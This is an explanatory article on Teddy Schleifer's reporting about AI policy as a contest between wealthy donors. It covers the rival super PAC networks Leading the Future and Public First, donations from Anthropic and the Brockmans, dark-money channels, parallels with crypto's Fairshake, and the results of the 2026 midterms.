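# Teddy Schleifer's reporting on AI policy as a contest between rich donors

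## Who is Teddy Schleifer, and how does he cover the money of the very rich?

Theodore (Teddy) Schleifer is an American journalist who reports on how the very rich spend their money on politics and philanthropy. He has worked on the politics desk of The New York Times since June 2024. Before that, he covered much the same people, many of them technology founders and investors, for Recode and Puck. He began reporting on artificial intelligence because it became part of their giving. People who build or invest in AI, and people who fear it, now spend heavily on American elections to gain a say in how governments regulate it.

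In a 2022 interview with The Almanac, a local news outlet south of San Francisco, Schleifer called it a caricature to think that tech donors cared mainly about tech issues. He said education, immigration and the climate mattered more to them, and few had much at stake in tech policy unless they ran a company, as Mark Zuckerberg did. That may still be true of most rich people in the industry, but it is not true of the AI donors. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that presses for stricter campaign-finance law, counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers and a handful of individuals to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. The total includes both Anthropic, which wants stronger rules, and investors who want lighter ones.

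Schleifer interned in the Times's Washington bureau in 2014, then went to the Houston Chronicle, where he broke the news that Senator Ted Cruz would run for president. He moved to CNN to cover that campaign and the big donors around it, and later led CNN Digital's coverage of money in politics. This history comes from a hiring memo by David Halbfinger, the Times's political editor, which Talking Biz News (2024) published.

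While at CNN, Schleifer noticed that although many reporters covered money in politics from Washington or companies and venture capital from San Francisco, few wrote about what happened after the founders got rich, he told Michael E. Hartmann of Philanthropy Daily in 2021. He took up that subject at Recode, Vox's technology site, and then at Puck, a subscription outlet covering Silicon Valley, Hollywood, Washington and Wall Street, which he joined as a founding partner in 2021. At Puck he became, "somewhat accidentally" by his own account, a leading authority on the giving of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX. After prosecutors indicted Bankman-Fried for fraud and campaign-finance crimes, Schleifer spent about a year publishing new details of Bankman-Fried's influence operation. The Times then hired Schleifer to lead its campaign-finance coverage through the 2024 election.

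### The donor as the unit of the story

Schleifer starts with a person who has money, where another reporter on technology policy might start with a bill or with what a new model can do. He asks who gave, how much, through what vehicle, and what the giver wanted in return. In 2022 he drew up a ranking of American "oligarchs" by their weight as political donors, which he discussed on Newcomer's *Keeping Tabs on the Oligarchs (w/Teddy Schleifer)*. Reid Hoffman and Eric Schmidt led on the left, and Peter Thiel and Larry Ellison on the right. He has conceded that such a ranking is very subjective.

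Schleifer told The Almanac that tech donors tend to start their own foundations for their own pet causes and collaborate less than rich people on Wall Street or in Houston's energy business. Their personalities therefore decide much of what gets money. His examples were Zuckerberg's attempt to fix the schools of Newark and Sean Parker's push for Opportunity Zones, a program of tax breaks for investment in poor areas. If he is right, knowing a donor helps predict what they will fund next.

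Schleifer also acknowledged a bias in this approach in the same interview. Asked about people who are merely millionaires, he criticized his own coverage for overstating the power of billionaires "to some extent" and understating that of the wealthy class as a whole. A reporter who starts with donors is also more likely to overlook voters, officials with convictions of their own and the ordinary work of lobbyists.

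Schleifer draws on election filings and on people who know the donors, often without naming those people. When FTX was collapsing in November 2022, he posted a message to Bankman-Fried's fellow donors and admirers, offering to talk anonymously or off the record. A reporter may print an anonymous source's remarks without the name, but normally may not print off-the-record remarks at all. Filings are more reliable, but they come late. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave $1 million to the super PAC Public First in May 2026, but the public didn't learn of it until mid-July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

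Insiders can fill such gaps, though what they say can soon be out of date. On June 30, 2026, an unnamed person told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind that super PAC, since a first gift of $20 million. That may well have been right at the time, but three weeks later the company announced a second $20 million.

### "EA-sympathetic", but for transparency first

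Some of the donors Schleifer covers belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. Its followers compare causes as different as malaria nets and pandemic preparedness by asking how much an extra dollar would achieve in each. Some take highly paid work so they can give the income away, and Bankman-Fried was the most famous example. Many EA donors rank the dangers of advanced AI among their top concerns, reasoning that even a small chance of a catastrophe for all of humanity outweighs most other harms. The largest EA funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose political activities Schleifer covered at Puck.

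Schleifer introduced himself to the movement's online forum in *A new media outlet focused in part on philanthropy* in 2022, before FTX fell. He called himself "EA-sympathetic" and said his reporting pursued a question central to the forum, how people with resources can do the most good. But he wrote that his main motive was to give the public new information about a philanthropic sector that is less transparent than many would like. Replying to a comment, he described his primary ideology as "pro-transparency above all else". Another commenter quoted an interview in which he said he did not approach the beat "as a critic or defender of the system".

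Schleifer had some reason to sound friendly in the post, since it invited forum members to subscribe to Puck and a journalist wants readers and sources in the communities he covers. He also wrote it three years before the AI super PACs existed. Still, the part about transparency fits what he told The Almanac that year, when he had no effective altruists to win over. He treated billionaires' influence as a fact rather than a term of abuse, and saw his job as unearthing facts and letting "the arguments fall where they may". A reporter who holds to that has no reason to go easier on a hidden gift because it funds AI safety.

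### What the filings show and what they hide

Much of the AI money moves through super PACs, which date from 2010. In January of that year, the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that corporations and unions may spend their own funds on advertisements for or against a candidate. In March, a federal appeals court held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that the government may not limit gifts to a committee that only makes such independent expenditures, as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* recounts. The courts reasoned that donation limits exist to prevent corruption, and that spending cannot corrupt a candidate who does not control it. That summer, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) put the rulings into practice with *AO 2010-11*, an opinion allowing such a committee to raise unlimited sums.

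According to Political Law Briefing (2026), a super PAC may take any amount from a company, a union, or an individual who is a citizen or green card holder. It may not give to candidates or parties or coordinate its activities with them. Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) describes an FEC decision that loosened the limits on coordination by letting candidates work with super PACs on paid canvassing, the hiring of people to knock on doors.

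Super PACs must report their donors and the recipients of their spending. Readers can therefore trace the money in Leading the Future, a network funded partly by Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, from the investors to the committees that buy the advertisements. In the second quarter of 2026, the network sent $10 million each to two affiliates, Think Big and American Mission, and kept $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

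After that, the money becomes hard to trace. By the time of a complaint in May 2026, Think Big had reported paying 96.8 percent of its disbursements, over $6.4 million, to a new company called Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had paid 94.4 percent of its own to another new company, formed on the same day. *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, from the advocacy group Campaign Legal Center, argues that both companies are shells that illegally hide the real vendors, but this is an accusation, not an FEC finding.

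Super PACs can also use timing to hide their donors legally. The same article describes one, Lead Left, that spent over $2.4 million on Democratic primaries and exploited reporting deadlines to keep its donors secret until after the vote.

Dark money is political spending whose original donors are not publicly disclosed. Donations to candidates are capped and donations to super PACs are not, but both kinds of donor are named in public filings. USAFacts' *Dark money definition* explains that donors can avoid this by giving to a nonprofit, often a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organization. The nonprofit can buy political advertising itself, in which case it must report certain spending but generally not its donors. It can also give the money to a super PAC, which lists the nonprofit as the donor. The Campaign Legal Center gives the example of SAG PAC, which registered in June 2024 and promptly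 spent $7 million against Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Its main listed funder was a nonprofit, Securing American Greatness.

Public First Action is also a 501(c)(4). It said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's first $20 million was at most about a quarter of that, and the public knows about it because the company chose to announce it. Anthropic (2026) says that neither of its gifts may be used to influence an election, yet Bloomberg Government headlined its story on the first one *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The restriction applies only to Anthropic's money, so the nonprofit can spend that money on its educational work and use other income for campaigns. A reporter who wants to know what a donor bought therefore has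 to look beyond the terms of the gift.

A 2025 opinion piece in the Bangor Daily News argued that the alarm over dark money is overstated and that disclosure exposes donors to harassment. It put nonprofits' own reported election spending in 2024 at $62 million, plus about $1 billion in gifts to super PACs and similar groups, out of roughly $16 billion for federal campaigns. *A Better Balance for Campaign Finance Disclosure* (Vandewalker, 2026) gives a higher figure of $1.9 billion, which is nearly double the previous record but still only about 12 percent of the $16 billion. The hidden share could easily be higher in the AI fight, where one of the two main networks raises so much through a nonprofit.

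The case for watching the very rich in particular rests on their share of campaign money. Billionaires and their immediate families supplied 0.3 percent of the money in federal elections before the 2010 ruling and 19 percent in 2024, when 300 families gave more than $3 billion. Two other Times reporters, Baker and Rich, published these figures in *The Scale of Billionaires' Campaign Donations Is Overwhelming U.S. Politics*. The figures leave out dark money, so the true share may be larger. Large donations don't guarantee results, however. Baker and Rich also report that the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin put $50 million behind a candidate for governor of Illinois in 2022 who lost the primary.

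### What the AI money is meant to influence

Most of the argument is about state laws and whether Congress should override them. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which also requires safety plans and incident reports.

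Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, co-wrote the New York law and then ran for Congress. The two AI networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Their total was small compared with the $10 billion that forecasters expected all political advertising to cost that year, but the amount spent on Bores was enormous for a single House primary.

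A state AI law can be an issue in a race for Congress because Congress can preempt it. Federal law outranks state law under the Constitution, so a single statute could displace every state's AI rules. Without one, opponents of those rules could face a separate fight in each state. Congress could replace the state rules with a strict national standard, a light one, or nothing. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leading the Future launched the next month, and by February 2026 it planned to spend $125 million that year to fill Congress with supporters of lighter regulation, Bloomberg Government reported. Anthropic has backed the new state transparency laws and wants governments to go further, with civil penalties and the power to slow or block the release of a model that could cause a catastrophe.

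## Whom does Schleifer put on each side of the AI fight?

Schleifer puts accelerationists on one side and AI safety donors on the other. "Accelerationists" is his word for AI investors and executives who want fast development and light regulation, though many of them would choose another name. The safety donors pay for research, advocacy or campaigns because they think advanced AI could do grave harm. The leading names on both sides have changed since 2024, when he was writing about a Facebook co-founder who wanted to defeat Donald Trump. By 2026 he was describing a war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

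### Moskovitz against "the Andreessens and Musks of the world"

*DustinBucks*, Schleifer's (2024) profile of Dustin Moskovitz, published in Puck on March 20, 2024, opens at the Fairmont Hotel in San Francisco, where President Biden had gone in February to meet Moskovitz. Moskovitz had probably done more than any other donor to put Biden in the White House, but the two had never met. The official purpose was to discuss AI safety, which had absorbed Moskovitz for a year or two. Schleifer thought it was obvious that Biden's side really hoped Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, would pay for another campaign.

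The couple had given heavily twice before. In 2016 they committed $20 million to groups backing Hillary Clinton. *Facebook co-founder promises to pledge $20 million to defeat Trump* (Bykowicz, 2016), an Associated Press story, quoted Moskovitz as saying that Trump's appeal to Americans who felt left behind was "quite possibly a deliberate con". In October 2020 Recode, where Schleifer then worked, traced at least $22 million from Moskovitz to a late burst of television advertising against Trump (quoted in Political Wire, 2020). Schleifer later put Moskovitz's total for that election at more than $50 million, and an unnamed source told him that dark money probably doubled it. He was also told that the couple gave Biden's campaign at least one check for $929,000 after the Fairmont meeting.

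Schleifer found Moskovitz unlike any other very rich donor he had covered, and almost hostile to buying influence. In a 2016 essay, Moskovitz wrote that he and Tuna had "reservations about anyone using large amounts of money to influence elections". They gave anyway because they believed they should do as much good as they could with the tools they had. Moskovitz later regretted starting so late.

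Puck's summary of the profile describes Moskovitz as "finally leaning into his power" and aiming to beat back "the Andreessens and Musks of the world", though an editor may have written that line. It sets Moskovitz against Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who would soon become one of the largest donors in AI politics, but the fight it describes was over the presidency, and Moskovitz was paying to defeat Trump. His only comment to Schleifer about the meeting was that he and Tuna were excited to meet Biden and thank him for his work, which doesn't show what AI laws he wanted.

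### Leading the Future and its four big donors

In August 2025 The New York Times reported that Silicon Valley had pledged up to $200 million to two new super PACs. Meta had put tens of millions of dollars into one, which focused on California. Andreessen Horowitz, the firm Andreessen runs with Ben Horowitz, was backing the other, Leading the Future, with $50 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna were to give another $50 million, according to Telecom Live's *Rise of AI lobby in Silicon Valley*. Outlets that repeated the Times's early stories about these groups often credited only the newspaper, so it is safer to attribute their accounts to the paper than to treat them as Schleifer's own wording.

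Moskovitz had backed one party's candidates for president, but these donors funded Leading the Future to help or attack politicians of either party according to their position on AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) wrote in the Fortune article *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* that the group promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States. It chose one leader from each party. Josh Vlasto had worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and was also a strategist for Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network. Zac Moffatt had been digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign.

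The main super PAC funds Think Big in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. Citation Needed, which tracks the tech industry's political money, points out that this lets the same few backers support friendly candidates in both parties. A nonprofit, Build American AI, argues for the same policies and does not have to name its donors.

Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, explained the firm's support by writing that it wanted to back politicians who understood the promise of AI. With the wrong policies, McCune wrote, "we risk ceding the future of AI" and with it the country's economic strength and security. Both the firm and OpenAI had earlier supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

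Leading the Future doesn't oppose every rule, though. It supported New York's AI law after Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to weaken the bill's reporting requirements and penalties, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. It continued to oppose one of the lawmakers who had backed the stronger version. The group's leaders say they want a national framework for AI, and the dispute is over how much that framework would require of the companies.

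Leading the Future had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026. All but about $500,000 came from four people, according to the *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, compiles from federal filings. Andreessen and Horowitz had given $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman had given $12.5 million each. Elon Musk, whom Puck had paired with Andreessen in 2024, is not on the tracker's list of top donors.

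### Public First, and a company's name on the check

In November 2025, the Times reported that the other side, people worried about the direction of AI, was setting up its own super PAC, Public First, and planned to spend $50 million to $100 million on the 2026 elections. Eth, in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, saw this as a real change in the balance of power because the industry had until then faced no organized opponent of any size. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, ran the new network.

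Public First also has one super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans, plus a bipartisan one that carries the network's name. But a nonprofit, Public First Action, heads the network and funds all three, so the network's donors are harder to identify than Leading the Future's. The nonprofit supplied about $7.9 million of the $8.4 million that Defending Our Values had raised by the end of September 2026, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* page.

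The network gained its best-known donor on February 12, 2026, when Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action. In its statement, Anthropic (2026) said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments made AI policy. It asked for four things:

- transparency rules for the companies that build the most powerful models;
- a strong federal framework, with no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards;
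- export controls on AI chips;
- targeted regulation of the nearest dangers, AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Anthropic said these policies would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself, and that the transparency rules should spare smaller developers. Carson's position on preemption is close to Anthropic's. He said preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach.

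Each camp justified its spending as a response to the other. Anthropic complained that "vast resources" had flowed to groups opposing AI safeguards. Six months earlier, Vlasto and Moffatt had said they were building a counterforce to "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI down. Both claims had some basis. Leading the Future had already raised tens of millions of dollars, and philanthropies had funded AI safety work for years, although much of that money had gone to research and advocacy rather than elections.

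The February gift also changed how reporters described the fight. Anthropic had now openly put its own money into one of the networks, while the president of OpenAI, its main commercial rival, was funding the other. Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) said the gift set up a fight with OpenAI and cited the Times for the size of the opposing fund. Despite the headline, the gift went to the nonprofit, not a super PAC.

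### A "proxy war" between two companies

Schleifer gave his fullest account of this fight in late May 2026. He wrote that one network, Public First, was allied with Anthropic and the other, Leading the Future, was aligned with OpenAI. He called their "financial duel" "effectively a proxy war between two of the biggest A.I. companies", in a passage that Pixel Envy's *Powerful A.I. Super PACs Duel Over U.S. Midterm Elections* reproduced. By then the two networks had spent nearly $24 million on the midterms and promised over $100 million more.

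Schleifer reported in *Rival AI Super PACs Clash in Midterm Election Spending War* that the fight had led to canceled ad bookings, wounded pride and "fearful candidates ducking for cover". One network refused to work with the other even in races where both nominally backed the same candidate. This suggests that each cared about whom the winner would feel indebted to, as well as the winner's views on AI. Had they cared only about those views, they could have shared a candidate without much trouble.

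OpenAI disputed this account of its role. According to the newsletter Obsolete, a spokesman told the Times that the company and the super PAC were separate. OpenAI then wrote on its website that it had "not made donations to any super PACs". Pixel Envy's writer thought this was technically true but not very meaningful, because Brockman was funding the group and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had encouraged its founding. Hashim and Irwin (2026) go further in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, writing that Lehane helped found the group.

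OpenAI is therefore connected to the super PAC, but "proxy war" describes the people involved better than the money. The phrase leaves out Leading the Future's largest donors, Andreessen and Horowitz, who run an investment firm rather than an AI lab and gave two-thirds of what the group had raised by March. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports that all of the $25 million the group raised in the first quarter of 2026 came from their side. So when Schleifer described the group as aligned with OpenAI, nobody at OpenAI had given it anything in its latest reported quarter.

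The phrase fits Anthropic better. The company has given Public First Action a total of $40 million, and its staff have also paid for election work directly. Transformer's list of donors to the Public First super PAC accounts for all of the $4.9 million the committee had raised by the end of September 2026, and people at Anthropic gave nearly two-thirds of it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million, and the researcher Peter Lofgren gave almost as much.

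Other reporters also saw a fight between companies. Quartz presented the campaign spending as an extension of the feud between Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and called it the AI industry's first true spending war in Washington. Campaign Legal Center instead groups OpenAI, Anthropic, Andreessen and Brockman together as "Big AI", a very small group of companies and rich people who all stand to profit from the technology and are buying influence over its rules. On that view, the opposing side is the public, which has no comparable fund. This grouping is a useful corrective to the idea that one of the two networks must be speaking for ordinary voters, but it hides a real disagreement, because Anthropic is asking for laws that Leading the Future's donors have spent heavily to prevent.

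### Does Moskovitz fund Public First?

Accelerationists have kept criticizing Moskovitz even as companies took the lead in the fight over AI policy. In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" and named Moskovitz as one of its funders, Fortune (2025) reported. A 2026 report by the Bull Moose Project put Moskovitz's grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, at the center of a network that had spent $5.9 billion. The New York Post publicized the report in an article that Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called deceptive.

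No public record confirms that Moskovitz is also behind Public First, though that would be a natural conclusion. He is not among the listed donors to the Public First super PAC, and that list is effectively complete up to the end of September. He is also not on the Republican committee's list, where the named donors again account for nearly all the money.

That leaves the nonprofit, which does not publish its donors. In April 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported that Anthropic was the only donor anyone had disclosed. The terms of Anthropic's gift ruled out using it for federal elections, so the article calculated that at least $5.5 million from other donors had reached the super PACs by then. Moskovitz could plausibly be one of them, since several of the donors who have given openly have ties to effective altruism, the movement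 his grantmaking has long supported. But this is only a guess, and many other people could have given the money.

The better-documented part of his role is indirect. Coefficient Giving has for years helped fund the groups that study and publicize the dangers of AI. Curi (2026) reports in the Axios article *AI safety money floods into political races* that Coefficient Giving has close ties to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Andreessen gave $25 million, under his own name, to a super PAC with an announced position on AI law, whereas Moskovitz's known campaign money went toward defeating Trump and his AI money went to organizations that mostly do not run campaigns.

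### The donor who pulled out

On September 30, 2026, Schleifer and his Times colleague Mike Isaac reported that the Brockmans had backed out of half of their promised gift to the super PAC Leading the Future. The group had said the couple would give $25 million in both 2025 and 2026. In February it told the Times that the second payment would arrive by the end of March, but the money never came. In June Brockman wrote to OpenAI's staff that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become, and that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Ten days earlier, OpenAI had said publicly that no outside political group spoke for it.

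Pressure from OpenAI employees appears to have contributed to Brockman's reversal. Some of them had criticized the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC backed by tech workers. Guardrails Alliance claimed some credit for the reversal. Neither the Brockmans nor Leading the Future would comment to the Times, so Brockman's own explanation comes from the Slack message.

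In October, a spokesman for another Leading the Future backer, the investor and major Democratic donor Ron Conway, said Conway regretted ever giving to the group. Hashim and Irwin found that the group reported no new donations for the third quarter, though it and its affiliates still had more than $20 million.

By that point employees had also become donors, and where they worked did not reliably indicate which side they chose. Curi names an OpenAI researcher, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, as a donor to candidates who favor regulation. Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave $250,000 to the Public First super PAC, and Todor Markov, who works at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave $50,000 to its Republican affiliate. Meta itself had funded one of the two super PACs in the Times's August 2025 story.

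Some of the new donors say that Leading the Future drove them to give. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who put $500,000 into Public First, told Transformer that "the OpenAI/a16z [Andreessen Horowitz] PAC motivated me in particular". Jacob Eliosoff, a member of New York's effective altruism community who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising, because he did not want politicians to stay silent for fear of a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity".

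## Why does Schleifer compare AI money with crypto money, and does the comparison hold?

In a February 2026 post, Schleifer wrote that the crypto industry's spending in the 2024 elections had shaped both AI camps. He said the accelerationists wanted to repeat it, and that some of the operatives and donors were the same. The accelerationists hoped to copy crypto's way of making legislators afraid to regulate an industry, which seemed to have worked very well in 2024. By the end of 2026, the method's record looked much worse for both crypto and AI.

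### How Fairshake worked

Fairshake, the crypto super PAC network, raised far more than a single industry normally brings to congressional elections. It and its affiliates entered 2024 with more than $85 million. Fortune (2024) noted that this was more than the National Rifle Association and its opponent Everytown for Gun Safety had raised combined. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the network eventually raised $260 million, about three times what the pro-Israel group AIPAC raised for the same elections. Americans for Financial Reform reports that Fairshake spent $131 million on 71 congressional races.

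Fairshake used much of this money against a few prominent opponents. Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman who had criticized crypto, ran for the Senate in California. Fairshake spent $10 million on ads against her in the primary, more than most candidates spend on their whole campaigns. The ads attacked her over matters such as her alleged mistreatment of her staff and didn't discuss her views on crypto, which hardly any voters cared about. Porter came third and left Congress. Astral Codex Ten concedes that she might have lost anyway, but other politicians could see what had happened to her.

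Fairshake's largest target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto skeptic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. It spent $40 million to defeat him, according to *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026). When he lost, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate".

The threat was then meant to influence politicians whom Fairshake never attacked. A person familiar with the strategy told the New Yorker that "if you are anti we will tear you apart", as quoted in Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*. Fairshake helped friendly politicians of both parties. Congress later passed a major law on stablecoins, digital tokens that usually track the dollar, and made progress on a broader crypto bill. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) presents both as results of the spending, though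 crypto also had a friendly president by then.

Some of Fairshake's reputation may have been undeserved even in 2024. Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* quotes a person with direct knowledge of Fairshake's deliberations who said it was "pretty much just drafting off of" AIPAC, which had spent in many of the same races. Brown might have lost without Fairshake's spending, since he was a Democrat seeking reelection in a state that Trump won easily. But Semafor found that Fairshake played a pivotal role in close House races in Arizona, Texas and Washington, where it spent earlier and much more than AIPAC.

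### The people who worked on both

Schleifer was right about the overlap in personnel. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future had been a Fairshake spokesman since 2023. OpenAI's Chris Lehane sat on the board of the crypto exchange Coinbase and helped establish Fairshake. White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, reports that when Coinbase employees doubted that a bloc of crypto voters existed, Lehane told them the company would invent one. Andreessen Horowitz had also been a major Fairshake donor, and Fortune reported that it added $25 million to its earlier gifts in May 2024.

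Ron Conway, who came to regret giving to Leading the Future, had earlier given $500,000 to Fairshake. He broke with Fairshake in a furious email in 2024 after it bought $12 million of ads for Brown's opponent. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) tells this story and notes how closely Leading the Future followed Fairshake. For example, Leading the Future planned candidate scorecards like those of Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group that Coinbase founded.

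The ads were similar too. Before the March 2026 Texas primary, a Leading the Future affiliate spent about $372,000 on an ad promoting Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the ad praised his support for investing in technology to "defeat China" but never explicitly mentioned AI. Gober won the nomination.

Crypto donors don't always back the accelerationist side on AI. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the crypto company Ripple, funded You Can Push Back, a super PAC that supported candidates who favored AI regulation. Ripple had been one of Fairshake's largest donors.

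Safety advocates were discussing crypto's success well before Schleifer's post. In 2025, Eth called the new AI super PACs an attempt to copy that success and to "intimidate politicians away from pursuing AI regulations". The blog Astral Codex Ten argued that political spending in America is so small that a committed group could resist the super PACs. If a thousand effective altruists each gave candidates the legal maximum of about $7,000, they would raise $7 million. The blog asked readers to start with Alex Bores, who had announced his run for Congress that day, and predicted that Andreessen's super PAC would attack him.

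### The test in New York's 12th district

Within weeks, Leading the Future had named Bores, the co-author of New York's AI law, as its top target. He was one of several Democrats seeking an open House seat in Manhattan. The group spent more than $8.1 million against him. If he lost badly, other state legislators would have a reason to leave AI alone. Bores saw the race that way too. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026), he wrote in The Nation that the result would show other politicians whether anyone could restrain AI at all.

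Unlike Porter, Bores had rich defenders. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counted $19 million from super PACs supporting him, more than twice what Leading the Future spent. Sledge's total for the race, $21.3 million, is lower than Rogelberg's $27 million because it covers only Leading the Future and Public First. Rogelberg's also includes the safety side's other super PACs. Transformer listed two of these during the campaign, Larsen's You Can Push Back and Dream NYC. The counts still don't match perfectly. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives Public First alone about $15 million, which would put the two networks' combined spending nearer $23 million.

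Leading the Future complained that its opponents were using five "dark-money super PACs" to support Bores, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*. The complaint had some merit, since the largest pro-Bores committee in Transformer's list drew on money from Public First's undisclosed donors.

Bores lost the June primary to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. But the attacks may have helped Bores more than they hurt him. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin also said the group didn't celebrate the result, which he took as a sign that it knew it wasn't responsible (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

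Calvin supports AI regulation, so he had reason to tell the story this way. The poll numbers also don't distinguish the effect of the backlash from that of the $19 million spent on Bores's behalf, though that money might never have come without the attacks. But Lasher was the favorite and had $10 million of help from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so Leading the Future can't claim much credit for Bores's defeat either.

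It also gained little on policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the same AI law and supported a moratorium on building data centers. On election night he told both AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". Public First was disappointed too. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to say it elected a champion of AI regulation.

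Two months before the vote, Leicht explained in *Failing the Future* why even a Bores defeat might not scare anyone. Fairshake created a "climate of fear" because the candidates it opposed seemed to have lost for an obvious reason. If people keep arguing about whether the money worked, legislators can take comfort in believing it didn't. Some might even decide that fighting the accelerationists is a quick way to get free publicity and donations from the safety side. This seems the best explanation of what went wrong in New York, and it would hold even if the ads did cost Bores some votes.

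### Why a high win rate means little

Bores's defeat did not lower Leading the Future's win rate. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won their primaries, two were still waiting for theirs, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois, had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's. These figures, reported by CNBC, let both groups claim to be winning.

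A group can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake did this in 2024 and again in 2026, when a spokesman said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent supported the losing side.

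Small gifts to safe candidates reward friends in Congress and may make a legislator quicker to take the donor's call. But they can't show that the donor is able to end a political career, which was the basis of Fairshake's reputation.

Leading the Future mostly kept to safe seats in the general election. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's findings, reports that the group had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26. Its total then reached about $10 million, and it left the rest of its money unspent. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centers. Leading the Future may also have wanted to save money for later fights,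 but Fairshake had become feared by spending heavily in races it could lose.

### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to White's tracker, which Stan cites. Crypto groups spent about $170 million, more than twice as much. Unlike the crypto money, the AI money came from two camps that wanted different laws.

The largest AI spending on a competitive general-election race was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future's affiliates backed Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. Stan puts their spending at $4.8 million and White at nearly $4.1 million. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The table shows the results of other contested races with AI spending, using White's figures from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

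| Race | AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance, the tech workers' group, against her in the general election | Buckhout lost in November |
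| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

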